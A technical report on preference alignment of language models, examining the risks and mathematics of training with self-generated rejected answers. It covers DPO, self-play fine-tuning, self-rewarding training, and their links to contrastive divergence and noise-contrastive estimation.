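# Risks of training a language model against its own answers in preference alignment

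## Background: preference training and where the rejected answers come from

Preference alignment is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, and training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Developers use this stage to make models more helpful, to teach them which requests to refuse, and to improve qualities such as writing style that are easier to judge than to define. In many current systems, the worse answer comes from the model being trained, and often the better one does too. This makes the data inexpensive to produce and targets mistakes the model actually makes. It also means that changes in the model change its training data, which in turn changes the model. Older machine-learning methods with this property could fail in well-known ways.

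### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its $m$ tokens:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}p_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), and $y_{<j}$ is the tokens already written. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt, and sampling an answer means drawing from that distribution. A product of several hundred numbers below one is tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. A probability of 0.02 corresponds to a log-probability of about −3.9. For an answer of a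 few hundred tokens, a log-probability of −200 would not be unusual.

A model fresh from pretraining on large amounts of text continues whatever it receives, and does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes that. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the parameters to raise the log-probability of those answers, which means minimising

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

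where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset. The loss reaches its minimum when the model's distribution equals the distribution of answers in the data. SFT only supplies examples to copy, though. A fluent answer with an invented statistic in it loses probability only because all the probabilities must sum to one.

Preference pairs add explicit examples of what to avoid. A person, or another model acting as judge, compares two answers to the same prompt. The accepted answer is the positive, $y^+$, and the rejected answer is the negative, $y^-$. To turn such verdicts into something a model can learn from, researchers usually adopt the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

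$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

### The DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to use preference pairs, first trains a separate reward model to estimate $r$. It then trains the language model to produce answers with a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the reward model. Their starting point is the known solution to the RLHF problem. For a given reward, the best model has the form

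$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model against which training measures every change, normally the model as it stood after SFT. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, far too large to compute. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

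and since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the $Z(x)$ term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which needs nothing beyond the two models' log-probabilities. The margin of a pair is the implicit reward of the positive minus that of the negative. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to widen it:

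$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)-\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

In an example with two very short answers and $\beta=0.5$, the reference model gives the positive answer a probability of 0.02 and the negative 0.10. The trained model starts out identical to the reference, so the implicit rewards and the margin are all zero, and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$. Some steps later, the trained model gives the positive 0.04 and the negative 0.05. The implicit rewards are now $0.5\log 2\approx0.35$ and $0.5\log 0.5\approx-0.35$, so the margin is 0.69 and the loss has fallen to 0.41. The negative is still more probable than the positive, because the margin measures only how the probabilities have changed relative to the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio between the two probabilities would have to change by a factor of 1,024 to reach the same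 margin, instead of a factor of 4. A small $\beta$ therefore allows much larger departures from the reference.

Each DPO step raises the log-probability of the positive and lowers that of the negative, scaling both pushes by $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The $\sigma$ factor is one half at the start, one third at a margin of 0.69, and under 5% at a margin of 3, so pairs that the model already separates well contribute almost nothing. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. The margin can therefore grow even when the positive loses probability, as long as the negative loses more.

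### Who writes the negative

The formula is the same whoever wrote the two answers, and many developers take them from people or from other models. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, was trained with preferred answers from Qwen 3 32B and rejected answers from Qwen 3 0.6B, which has roughly one fiftieth of the parameters. The gap was wide enough that the developers could assume the larger model's answer was better without judging each pair. Such a dataset is complete before preference training begins. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of on-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes this as a major drawback of plain DPO, because the collected answers may differ from what the model in training would write.

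The alternative is a self-generated negative, a rejected answer sampled from the model being trained or from a recent checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they outlined a procedure in which the reference model writes both answers and people label them, but added that practitioners would prefer to reuse public datasets. Developers who sample from their own model can do so once before training, in rounds using the latest checkpoint each time, or throughout training from the current model, which is called online DPO. Fresher samples match the model's current mistakes more closely, but developers have to sample and judge them during the training run.

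### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, proposed a loop that needs only an SFT model and the dataset that produced it. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) runs as follows:

1. Take the prompts $x$ and the human-written answers $y$ from the SFT dataset.
2. Let the current checkpoint $p_{\theta_t}$ write its own answer $y'$ to every prompt.
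3. Train a new model on the pairs, with the human answer as the positive and the checkpoint's answer as the negative.
4. Make the new model the checkpoint, and return to step 2.

The loss in step 3 is

$$L_{\text{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

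Because $\log(1+e^{-z})$ equals $-\log\sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The data differ because nobody compares the answers in SPIN, and the human answer is assumed to be better. The reference model also changes each round, since the previous checkpoint is used both to generate the rejected answers and as the reference. Every round therefore starts from a margin of zero.

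Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game between two players. The main player learns to score human answers higher than the opponent's, while the opponent learns to write high-scoring answers without moving far from its previous version. If the score takes the form $\lambda\log(p_\theta/p_{\theta_t})$, the model trained to tell the answers apart is also the improved opponent, so one training run updates both players.

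One example in the SPIN paper is a question about how commuters in Southampton travel. The SFT model gave precise and probably invented figures, such as 55% by car and 23% by public transport. The answer in the dataset included a disclaimer about having no current data and mentioned buses. After one round of SPIN, the model gave a similar disclaimer and no percentages. This is a single chosen example, but it illustrates what a self-generated negative can add, because SFT on data from the same collection had not stopped the model from giving such figures.

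In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 50,000 prompts per round, and from the second round on, the training set also included the previous round's samples. The "human" answers came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues written by OpenAI's models. SPIN evidently needs answers from an author better than the model in training, though not necessarily a human one.

### Repeated DPO on the model's own ranked answers

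In the other common loop the model writes both sides of the pair. It samples several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, the highest-scoring answer becomes the positive and the lowest-scoring one the negative, and a round of DPO follows. Then the new model writes the next batch. This procedure had the name iterative DPO by 2023, and its judge was a fixed reward model from outside. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, handed the judging to the model as well. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written instruction examples and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Self-rewarding training then went through these steps:

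1. A separate, fixed chat model wrote new prompts, with existing ones as a pattern.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model graded each answer from 0 to 5, three times over, and the researchers averaged the grades.
4. The best and worst answers formed a pair, unless their grades were equal.
5. DPO with $\beta=0.1$ on 3,964 such pairs produced the next model, which wrote and graded the answers for 6,942 further pairs, and DPO on those produced the last one.

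With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the model from the first DPO round won 55.5% of comparisons against its predecessor and lost 11.7%. The second round brought a similar gain, with 47.7% wins and 12.5% losses. The model's grades also agreed more closely with human rankings. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that the method mostly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

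SPIN trains the model towards a fixed set of answers, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge limits how good it can get. Self-rewarding training has no such built-in limit, but after the initial fine-tuning no outside answer or verdict corrects the grader. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) consider the evaluator's reliability the common bottleneck of all such methods.

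### Why developers use a model's own answers

The obvious reason to use a model's own answers is cost. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, whereas a model can write thousands of candidate answers overnight. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) add in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that high-quality human text is also running short. Sampling still takes a good deal of computation, and a person or an automated judge has to compare the answers unless the preferred ones are supplied in advance, as in SPIN.

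Rejected answers are more useful when the model is likely to write them itself, because making an already unlikely answer even less likely changes little in its behaviour. *CroCo* (2026) tested this on EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model. DPO on the model's own answers came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. When *CroCo* repeated the whole procedure with answers from another model, aya-3B, scores never rose more than 1.7 points above the starting point and often stayed flat or fell slightly. Aya-3B is a smaller model, so weaker answers could explain part of the gap, although the effect appeared regardless of which model supplied the outside data.

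Not everyone builds pairs this way. *Olmo 3* succeeded using two outside models, which is hard to reconcile with a strict rule that the answers must be the model's own. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes best practice as unsettled. In late 2024 the Tülu 3 team held that some of the answers had to come from the model in training. A year later, the rival view that the quality difference within a pair matters more than who wrote the answers had gained support. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) presents evidence that results depend mostly on the quality of the preferred answers and less on the quality of the rejected ones.

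Developers nonetheless routinely use self-generated pairs. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two openly developed Japanese models post-trained with SFT and then DPO, with no reinforcement learning. Each SFT model wrote four answers per prompt, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored them. For general helpfulness, the team kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 out of 10 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. It also dropped pairs if one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. That left about 154,600 pairs for the smaller model and 144,100 for the larger, and the team ran DPO on them with $\beta=0.5$. The team sampled answers only once, so the rejected answers grew steadily more out of date as training changed the model.

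The French company Mistral AI went further with the models in *Ministral 3* (2026) by using online DPO, in which the current model writes two answers to each prompt and a reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one. Some answers looped endlessly, and the developers made these lose automatically. They report a significant improvement over both SFT and DPO on a fixed dataset, and say that fresh sampling is particularly important for addressing endless answers. The preferred answers can also come from the model. For the safety pairs in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the developers compared refusals written by people with refusals their own SFT model wrote under special instructions, and chose the model's.

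Three concerns come from older methods that learn by contrast with generated samples, including contrastive divergence, noise-contrastive estimation, adversarial training and self-play in games. The generated samples, or negatives, can be so easy to tell from the positives that the model learns nothing from them. A model that trains against a changing version of itself can cycle, undoing in one round what it learned in another. Sampling can also miss whole modes, regions of answers to which the model assigns high probability, so that training leaves any errors there uncorrected.

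## Why a model's own samples can serve as negatives

Researchers first trained models against their own samples because they could compute the models' probabilities only up to an unknown constant. The likelihood gradient of such a model contains an average over the model's current outputs, which contrastive divergence approximates and noise-contrastive estimation avoids. The DPO loss has the same form as one version of noise-contrastive estimation, but a language model has no unknown constant, so the original reason for using negatives does not apply to it. Their effect on a language model depends on where the positives come from.

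### The positive and negative terms of the gradient

An unnormalised model gives every possible output $y$ a positive score $\tilde p_\theta(y)$, and the scores need not sum to one. (Many of the older models generated images or other data without a prompt, so $x$ is absent for now.) Dividing by the total turns scores into probabilities:

$$p_\theta(y)=\frac{\tilde p_\theta(y)}{Z_\theta},\qquad Z_\theta=\sum_{y'}\tilde p_\theta(y')$$

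For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, the sum $Z_\theta$ has $2^{784}$ terms, so nobody can compute it directly. Maximum likelihood training needs only its gradient. The gradient, written $\nabla$, collects the derivatives with respect to all the parameters, and a training step moves the parameters along it. Since $\nabla\tilde p_\theta=\tilde p_\theta\,\nabla\log\tilde p_\theta$,

$$\nabla\log Z_\theta=\frac{1}{Z_\theta}\sum_{y'}\nabla\tilde p_\theta(y')=\sum_{y'}p_\theta(y')\,\nabla\log\tilde p_\theta(y')$$

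The right-hand side is an average over the model's own distribution. The gradient of the log-likelihood, averaged over the data, is therefore

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log p_\theta(y)\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\nabla\log\tilde p_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{positive term}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\tilde p_\theta(y')\big]}_{\text{negative term}}$$

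The positive term raises the scores of real data, and the negative term lowers the scores of whatever the model generates. In a toy model with three possible outputs and an adjustable log-score for each, the gradient for each log-score is the output's frequency in the data minus its probability under the model. If the data frequencies are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the model's probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the gradients are +0.4, 0 and −0.4. The third output's score falls because the model produces it too often. Once the model's distribution matches the data, the two terms cancel and learning stops.

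### Contrastive divergence

Researchers can draw the samples needed to estimate the negative term without knowing $Z_\theta$ by running a Markov chain. The chain starts from some output and changes it at random, step by step, with probabilities that depend only on ratios of scores. After enough steps, the outputs follow the model's distribution. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, saw two obstacles. Long chains are slow, and their samples come from all over the model's distribution, so they vary enough to obscure the gradient. This variance also depends on the parameters, and can push them away from good settings even where the average gradient is zero. Hinton compares this to sand on a vibrating sheet of tin, which collects wherever the sheet is still.

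Hinton's remedy was to start the chain at the data and stop it early. With $k$ steps, the procedure (CD-k) is:

1. Take a training example $y$.
2. Start a Markov chain at $y$ and run it for $k$ steps, which gives $y'$.
3. Move the parameters along $\nabla\log\tilde p_\theta(y)-\nabla\log\tilde p_\theta(y')$.
4. Repeat with further examples.

Hinton used $k=1$ with products of experts, which are models that multiply many simple distributions together. One step sampled the model's hidden variables given the image and then a new image given the hidden variables, so $y'$ was a slightly distorted reconstruction of $y$. If the model assigns higher probability to images that differ systematically from the data, the chain drifts towards them even in one step, and the update counteracts the drift. Because the reconstruction resembles the original, the two gradients share much of their random variation,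 which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Hinton compares this to matched pairs in a clinical trial.

However, CD no longer follows the likelihood gradient exactly. Hinton derived it from a different objective and omitted a term of that objective's gradient, which accounts for how the reconstructions change with the parameters. In simulations, this term was small and rarely opposed the rest of the gradient. A short chain also gives little information about regions far from the data, where the model may hold probability that training never corrects.

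In *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines using Approximations to the Likelihood Gradient*, Tieleman (2008) still used few sampling steps per update but stopped restarting the chains. In persistent contrastive divergence, each chain continues from where it ended before the last parameter update. Each update changes the model only slightly, particularly at small learning rates, so the old state is usually still close to a fair sample from the model. Tieleman ran as many chains as there were examples in a batch and advanced each by one step per update. On handwritten digits, this method beat both CD-1 and CD-10, and CD-10 took about four times as long per update. Samples from a model trained with CD-1 barely looked like digits. On 5-by-5-pixel patches, the model was small enough to compute exact gradients for comparison, and persistent chains reached the same test log-likelihood as exact training,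 about −5.15. They did worse than CD-10 on a larger set of horse outlines, which Tieleman attributed to too little training time.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

In *Noise-contrastive estimation*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) took another route and turned the problem into classification. They mix real data with samples from a noise distribution $p_n$ that they know and can sample easily, and train the model to tell the two apart. With equal amounts of each, the model's probability that $y$ is real is

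$$h_\theta(y)=\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)+p_n(y)}=\sigma\big(\log p_\theta(y)-\log p_n(y)\big)$$

and training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log h_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{p_n}\big[\log\big(1-h_\theta(y)\big)\big]$$

This is logistic regression on a log-ratio of probabilities, which is also the form of DPO's implicit reward. NCE learns the unknown constant as another parameter. Maximum likelihood cannot do this, because increasing the constant would always increase the likelihood. In NCE, increasing it also makes the classifier more likely to mistake noise for data, which raises its loss on the noise samples.

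Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) proved in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* that with unlimited data the objective has its only maximum at the true distribution, provided the noise can produce everything the data can. With finite data, the choice of noise affects how accurate the estimates are. If the noise equals the data distribution and the model is already normalised, one noise sample per data point gives estimates with twice the variance of maximum likelihood, and ten give 1.1 times the variance. They recommend noise that resembles the data, because very different noise makes the classification too easy for the model to learn much. They also suggest fitting a rough model first and using that as the noise.

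### Copying the model into the noise

Goodfellow (2014), in *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, took this suggestion to its extreme and copied the current model into the noise distribution before every training step. In this procedure, called self-contrastive estimation, the model has to distinguish the data from its own samples. Immediately after each copy, $p_\theta=p_n$ and $h_\theta=\tfrac12$ for every output, so the model can never tell the two apart, but it still learns.

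The copy stays fixed while $\theta$ changes, so only $p_\theta$ has a derivative. Differentiating the two logarithms gives

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(1-h_\theta)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{p_n}\big[h_\theta\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y')\big]$$

Both weights equal one half. In the last term the samples come from a copy of $p_\theta$, so the average is

$$\sum_{y'}p_\theta(y')\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y')=\sum_{y'}\nabla p_\theta(y')=\nabla\,1=0$$

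Probabilities always sum to one, so their total cannot change. What remains is

$$\nabla J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\big]$$

which is half the maximum-likelihood gradient, and a larger learning rate makes up for the half. The objective itself gives no sign of progress. Its value is $-2\log2$ after every copy, however good the model has become.

The factor of one half comes from using a single negative per positive. Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues (2024), in *On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence*, studied a version of NCE in which the model picks the real item out of a group with $J$ noise samples. When the noise distribution equals the model, the expected gradient is $J/(J+1)$ of the likelihood gradient. When the two differ, the gradient also weights outputs incorrectly. In *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation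 is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues write the NCE gradient as the likelihood gradient with an extra weight $M/(M+r)$ on each output. Here $r$ is the output's probability under the model divided by its probability under the noise, and $M$ sets how heavily the noise counts. At $M=1$, an output that is 99 times as probable under the model as under the noise gets a weight of 1%, so errors there are slow to correct.

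This is a better reason to use the model's samples than necessity. Olmin and colleagues argue that the best noise resembles the model, while the usual advice is that it should resemble the data. In a test with five-dimensional Gaussian distributions, noise reset to the current model at every step gave the best convergence. Noise that learned to follow the model also did much better than noise drawn from the exact data distribution. The test was small and used easy distributions, but its results agree with the algebra.

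Generative adversarial networks use the same classification objective as NCE, but the generator learns by changing its samples to fool a separate classifier. Goodfellow showed that no classifier trained on that objective makes the generator's expected gradient equal to the likelihood gradient. In NCE, the model itself is the classifier, and the samples stay fixed. Chen and colleagues compare SPIN to adversarial networks, but SPIN's loss works like NCE in this respect, because the checkpoint's answers are stored text and the model learns by changing the probabilities it gives them.

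### DPO as picking out one real answer

For models that answer prompts, the constant $Z_\theta(x)$ differs from prompt to prompt, and learning a separate constant for each would be impractical. The group version of NCE avoids this, and Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, showed that it recovers the true parameters under weaker assumptions than the two-class version. It places one real answer $y_0$ among $J$ answers from a noise distribution $\mu$. If answer $i$ is the real one, the probability of the whole group is $p(y_i\mid x)$ times the noise probabilities of all the others. By Bayes' rule, with every position equally likely beforehand,

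$$P(y_0\text{ is real})=\frac{p(y_0\mid x)/\mu(y_0\mid x)}{\sum_{i=0}^{J}p(y_i\mid x)/\mu(y_i\mid x)}$$

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, connect this to preference training by choosing a particular model for $p$:

$$q_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_\theta(x)}\,\mu(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)}$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is DPO's implicit reward. Dividing by $\mu$ leaves $e^{\hat r_\theta}/Z_\theta(x)$, and $Z_\theta(x)$ cancels because it appears in every term. With a single noise sample, $y_0$ as the positive and $y_1$ as the negative,

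$$P(y^+\text{ is real})=\frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)}}{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)}+e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)}}=\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)-\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

The negative logarithm of this is the DPO loss. Olmin and colleagues had already shown that group NCE is a form of CD with one step of a suitable chain, so DPO is also connected to CD. On this reading, the rejected answer is a sample for estimating a normalising constant, and nobody has to judge it bad. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also derives the DPO loss, but from a bound on mutual information (a measure of how much one variable reveals about another). Its argument is looser, because the final formula has the reference model where the paper's definition has the distribution of the accepted answers.

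The losses match exactly, but the statistical interpretation needs more. It requires the positive to be a draw from the distribution that training aims at, and the negative to be a random draw from $\mu$. Human answers and random samples from a checkpoint fit this description, as in the first round of SPIN. The lowest-scoring of four answers does not, because a judge has selected it. The fitted distribution $q_\theta$ also differs from the language model. If $\mu$ is the reference model,

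$$q_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\beta}\,p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}$$

and the two coincide only at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.1$ this is a blend in which the reference model dominates, and the language model has to move well past the target before the blend matches it.

### A language model needs no Markov chain

A language model's next-token probabilities sum to one at every position, so the probabilities of all complete answers also sum to one, as long as generation always ends. The normalizing constant $Z$ is therefore 1 for any parameter values, and its gradient is zero. This means SFT can follow the exact likelihood gradient without using negatives.

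Sampling is easier too, because drawing one token after another gives an exact sample from the model's distribution, independent of the previous sample. No chain has to run until it settles and the bias from its starting point fades, so the errors that CD makes by stopping its chain early have no direct counterpart. Many developers introduce a different error by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens still more likely, so they draw from a narrower distribution than the model's own. Chen, Liu and colleagues generated candidate answers at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and only a temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged.

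Sampling from the blend $q_\theta$ again requires approximation, because $q_\theta$ has no convenient token-by-token form. Chen, Liu and colleagues returned to a one-step chain that picks among candidate answers with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r_\theta}$, so it favours negatives that score highly under the current model. Training with these negatives improved on plain DPO in their experiments.

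### The first step of a SPIN round

If SFT needs no negatives, what do they contribute in SPIN? The start of a round is simple enough to calculate, and the derivation worked out here follows Goodfellow's closely. Write $m$ for the margin of a pair. The gradient of the SPIN loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{SPIN}}=-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\big(\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

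At the start of a round the model equals the checkpoint that wrote the negatives. Every margin is zero, and every weight $\sigma(-m)$ is one half. The $y'$ are samples from the model itself, so their average gradient vanishes as before, and

$$\nabla L_{\text{SPIN}}=-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\nabla L_{\text{SFT}}$$

In expectation, then, a SPIN round begins as ordinary SFT with a smaller step. The negatives only add noise.

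In a simple example, a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The model gives A a probability of 0.8, the human answer is always B, and the only parameter is the log-odds of A. Raising it changes $\log p(\text{A})$ at a rate of 0.2 and $\log p(\text{B})$ at a rate of −0.8. Averaged over the model's own samples, the rate is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. SFT always pushes the log-odds down with a strength of 0.8. In SPIN, leaving out the common factor $\lambda/2$, the downward push is 1 when the sampled negative is A and 0 when it is B. This also averages 0.8 but varies from pair to pair.

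The two methods' pushes differ once the model has moved. Suppose it now gives each answer a probability of 0.5, while 80% of the stored negatives are still A. With $\lambda=0.1$, and including the factor $\lambda/2$ for both methods, the SFT push has fallen from 0.040 to 0.025, but the SPIN push has fallen only to 0.037. The old samples' contributions no longer average to zero, and they drive the model away from its previous checkpoint. As the margins widen, the weights shrink and the push weakens.

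*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves a stronger result for a variant of SPIN that draws fresh samples at every step and replaces the logistic loss with a linear one. The variant's expected gradient equals that of SFT throughout training, because the samples only estimate a sum that is always 1. Chen and colleagues rejected a linear loss for SPIN itself, which trains on stored samples, because the loss has no lower bound and training could push the negatives down without limit.

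The published results fit the idea that the negatives matter later in a round. The first round of SPIN raised the average score on six benchmarks by 2.66 points, whereas further passes of SFT over the original data gained no more than about 1%. Both methods share the same expected first step, so that step cannot explain the difference if the two runs are otherwise comparable.

The cancellation is also less exact from the second round on. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) points out that SPIN's official code takes negatives evenly from the two most recent checkpoints. The gradient from the older half does not average to zero under the current model, so it changes the model from the first step. *SPACE* (2025) uses the link to NCE to change the loss. It scores human and generated answers separately instead of by their difference, and the paper proves stable convergence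 to the data distribution.

### The first step when a judge ranks the model's answers

In self-rewarding training and online DPO, the positives also come from the model. The judge keeps them from canceling as the negatives do in SPIN, so the model still has something to learn from. The calculation, which is again this report's own, assumes that the model draws two independent answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and that the reference model equals the current model, as it does when each round starts from a new reference.

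All margins are again zero, so the update direction is

$$-\nabla L_{\text{DPO}}=\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla\log p_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

Let $w(y)$ be the win rate of an answer, meaning the probability that the judge prefers it to another random answer from the model. Each answer in the pair is equally likely to win, so an answer appears as the positive with probability $2w(y)\,p_\theta(y\mid x)$ and as the negative with probability $2\big(1-w(y)\big)p_\theta(y\mid x)$. Inserting both gives

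$$-\nabla L_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\big[(2w(y)-1)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\big[w(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The −1 drops out because it multiplies the model's average gradient, which is zero. The result is a policy gradient, the basic update of reinforcement learning, which raises the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward, here its win rate. The update pushes up answers that beat more than half of the model's other answers and pushes down the rest.

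When the negatives are samples that lost a comparison, rather than random samples from the model, they supply exactly half of the expected update, and the positives supply the other half. The negatives carry information because they lost. If the judge decided by coin toss, every answer would have a win rate of one half, and the expected update would be zero.

Self-rewarding training uses the best and worst of four answers. The principle is the same as with two, but the reward is different. Suppose the judge ranks answers consistently and without ties, and let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that a given answer beats. Going from two samples to four changes the factor from $2(2u-1)$ to $4\big(u^3-(1-u)^3\big)$. The factor rises from 1.6 to 2.9 for an answer that beats 90% of the others, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 for one that beats 60%.

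In the example with answers A and B, a judge who always prefers B teaches the model something only when a pair contains both answers, which happens in 32% of pairs. At $\beta=0.1$, the average push toward B is 0.016, compared with 0.040 when humans supply B every time. If the model gave B a probability of only 1%, the push would fall to 0.001, about a fiftieth of the push from SFT with the same scaling. An answer's win rate also depends on the answers it is compared with. An answer that beats most of the model's outputs at the start of training may be only average a few rounds later, and its reward then falls even though the text is the same.

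## How answers are chosen and labelled as negatives

Training makes any answer labelled as negative less likely, even if it is good. Developers can label every answer the model writes as negative, have an outside judge or automatic checker rank the answers, or have the model rank its own. Some ask a model to write a bad answer on purpose. All of these methods produce some false negatives, which are rejected answers that are at least as good as the accepted ones.

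### Rejecting every answer the model writes

SPIN labels the model's answer as the negative without comparing it to the human answer. If 20% of a model's answers are as good as the human ones, and SPIN samples one answer per prompt, then neither answer is better in 20% of the pairs, or 10,000 of the 50,000 pairs in a round. This share grows as the model improves, and reaches half when the model matches the human answers half the time.

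When both answers in a pair are equally good, the pair still produces a gradient, which moves probability from one good answer to the other. The gradients from the negatives cancel on average at the start of a round, so the harm comes later, when training makes the model less likely to give any of the answers its last checkpoint wrote, including the fifth that were good.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, tried to remove false negatives without a judge. They assume that good answers to a prompt resemble one another, while bad ones differ in many ways. Their method, Self-Contrast, has four steps:

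1. The SFT model writes 32 answers to each prompt.
2. An embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together, measures how similar each answer is to the one in the dataset.
3. The method discards the most similar answers, usually 75% of them, as possibly good.
4. It draws one or more negatives at random from the rest and runs DPO, with the dataset's answer as the positive.

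On prompts from UltraChat, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 5.90 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench after SFT and 6.55 after one round of SPIN. Self-Contrast reached 6.75 with one negative per prompt and 6.88 with eight. Liu and colleagues checked the labels with a reward model, counting a negative as correct if it scored below the dataset's answer. Stricter filtering made more labels correct, but beyond a point it made the trained model worse. The least similar answers are often off topic, and a model learns little from rejecting them. The best threshold also varied by dataset. On a dataset of helpfulness and safety dialogues, the researchers discarded only the most similar quarter of answers.

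Filtering changes what the model learns from the negatives. If they all come from the quarter of the model's answers least similar to the dataset's answer, each answer in that quarter appears four times as often as in a random sample. The gradient averages to zero over the model's own answers, so at the first step, pushing these answers down with weight 4 is equivalent to pushing them down with weight 3 and all the others up with weight 1. Similarity to the dataset's answer therefore acts as a reward. This works for an arithmetic problem with one correct result, but good advice on insomnia, one of the paper's examples, can differ completely from the dataset's answer and be labelled a negative.

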